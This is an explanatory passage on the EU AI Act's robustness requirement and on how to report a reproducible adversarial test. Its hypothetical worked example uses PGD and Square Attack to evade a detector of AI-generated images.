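Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack or a minimum robust accuracy, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until such methods exist, a provider can pass a loosely worded test by using a weak attack, and Cinà and colleagues warn that certification based on flawed tests may be invalid.

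### A worked report

Suppose a team tests a hypothetical open detector of AI-generated images. Another team would need the following settings to repeat the test.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Detector | Name, version 2.1, checksum of the weights file, 32-bit arithmetic |
| Decision rule | A score above 0.5 means "AI-generated" |
| Images | 1,000 AI-generated images, 250 from each of four named generators, and 1,000 real photographs; all 512 × 512 pixels, with a published file list |
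| Starting format | All 2,000 images saved as JPEG at quality 95 with the same software, then decoded to 8-bit colour |
| Attacker | Knows the weights and the preprocessing; wants AI-generated images to score 0.5 or less |
| Budget | At most 4 levels per colour value, measured on the decoded 512-pixel image |
| First attack | PGD on the raw score, before its conversion to a probability; 100 steps of 1 level; ten random starts; gradients computed through the resizing |
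| Second attack | Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries per image |
| After each attack | Round to whole levels, save as PNG, reload |
| Preprocessing | Bilinear resizing to 224 × 224 pixels with anti-aliasing, then division by 255 |
| Counting rule | An AI-generated image counts as detected only if the reloaded results of all runs score above 0.5 |
| Software | Name, version and code revision of every library; random seeds; type of GPU |

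The team reports the detection rate at several budgets, always counting the worst result for each image.

| Budget in levels | AI-generated images detected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% |
| 1 | 78.4% |
| 2 | 55.1% |
| 4 | 30.5% |
| 8 | 6.2% |
| 255 | 0.0% |

The team also reports that the detector wrongly flags 3.0% of the real photographs after the same saving and resizing. With perturbations limited to 4 levels, the detection rate is 30.6% under PGD alone and 56.0% under Square Attack alone. Square Attack succeeds on one image where PGD failed, and doubling PGD's steps to 200 adds no further successes. The team publishes every image's score before and after each attack, so others can apply a different threshold or make a paired comparison.

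The full claim is then that, at a threshold of 0.5, version 2.1 detects at most 30.5% of these AI-generated images when an attacker with full access may change each colour value by up to 4 levels. For new images from the same four generators, the sampling error is about 2.9 points either way. A second team with the same files and settings should detect within a few images of the original 305. If it detects 340, the resizing code and library versions should be compared first. If it detects 200 using a better attack with the same budget, the original measurement was repeatable, but its bound was at least ten points too high.
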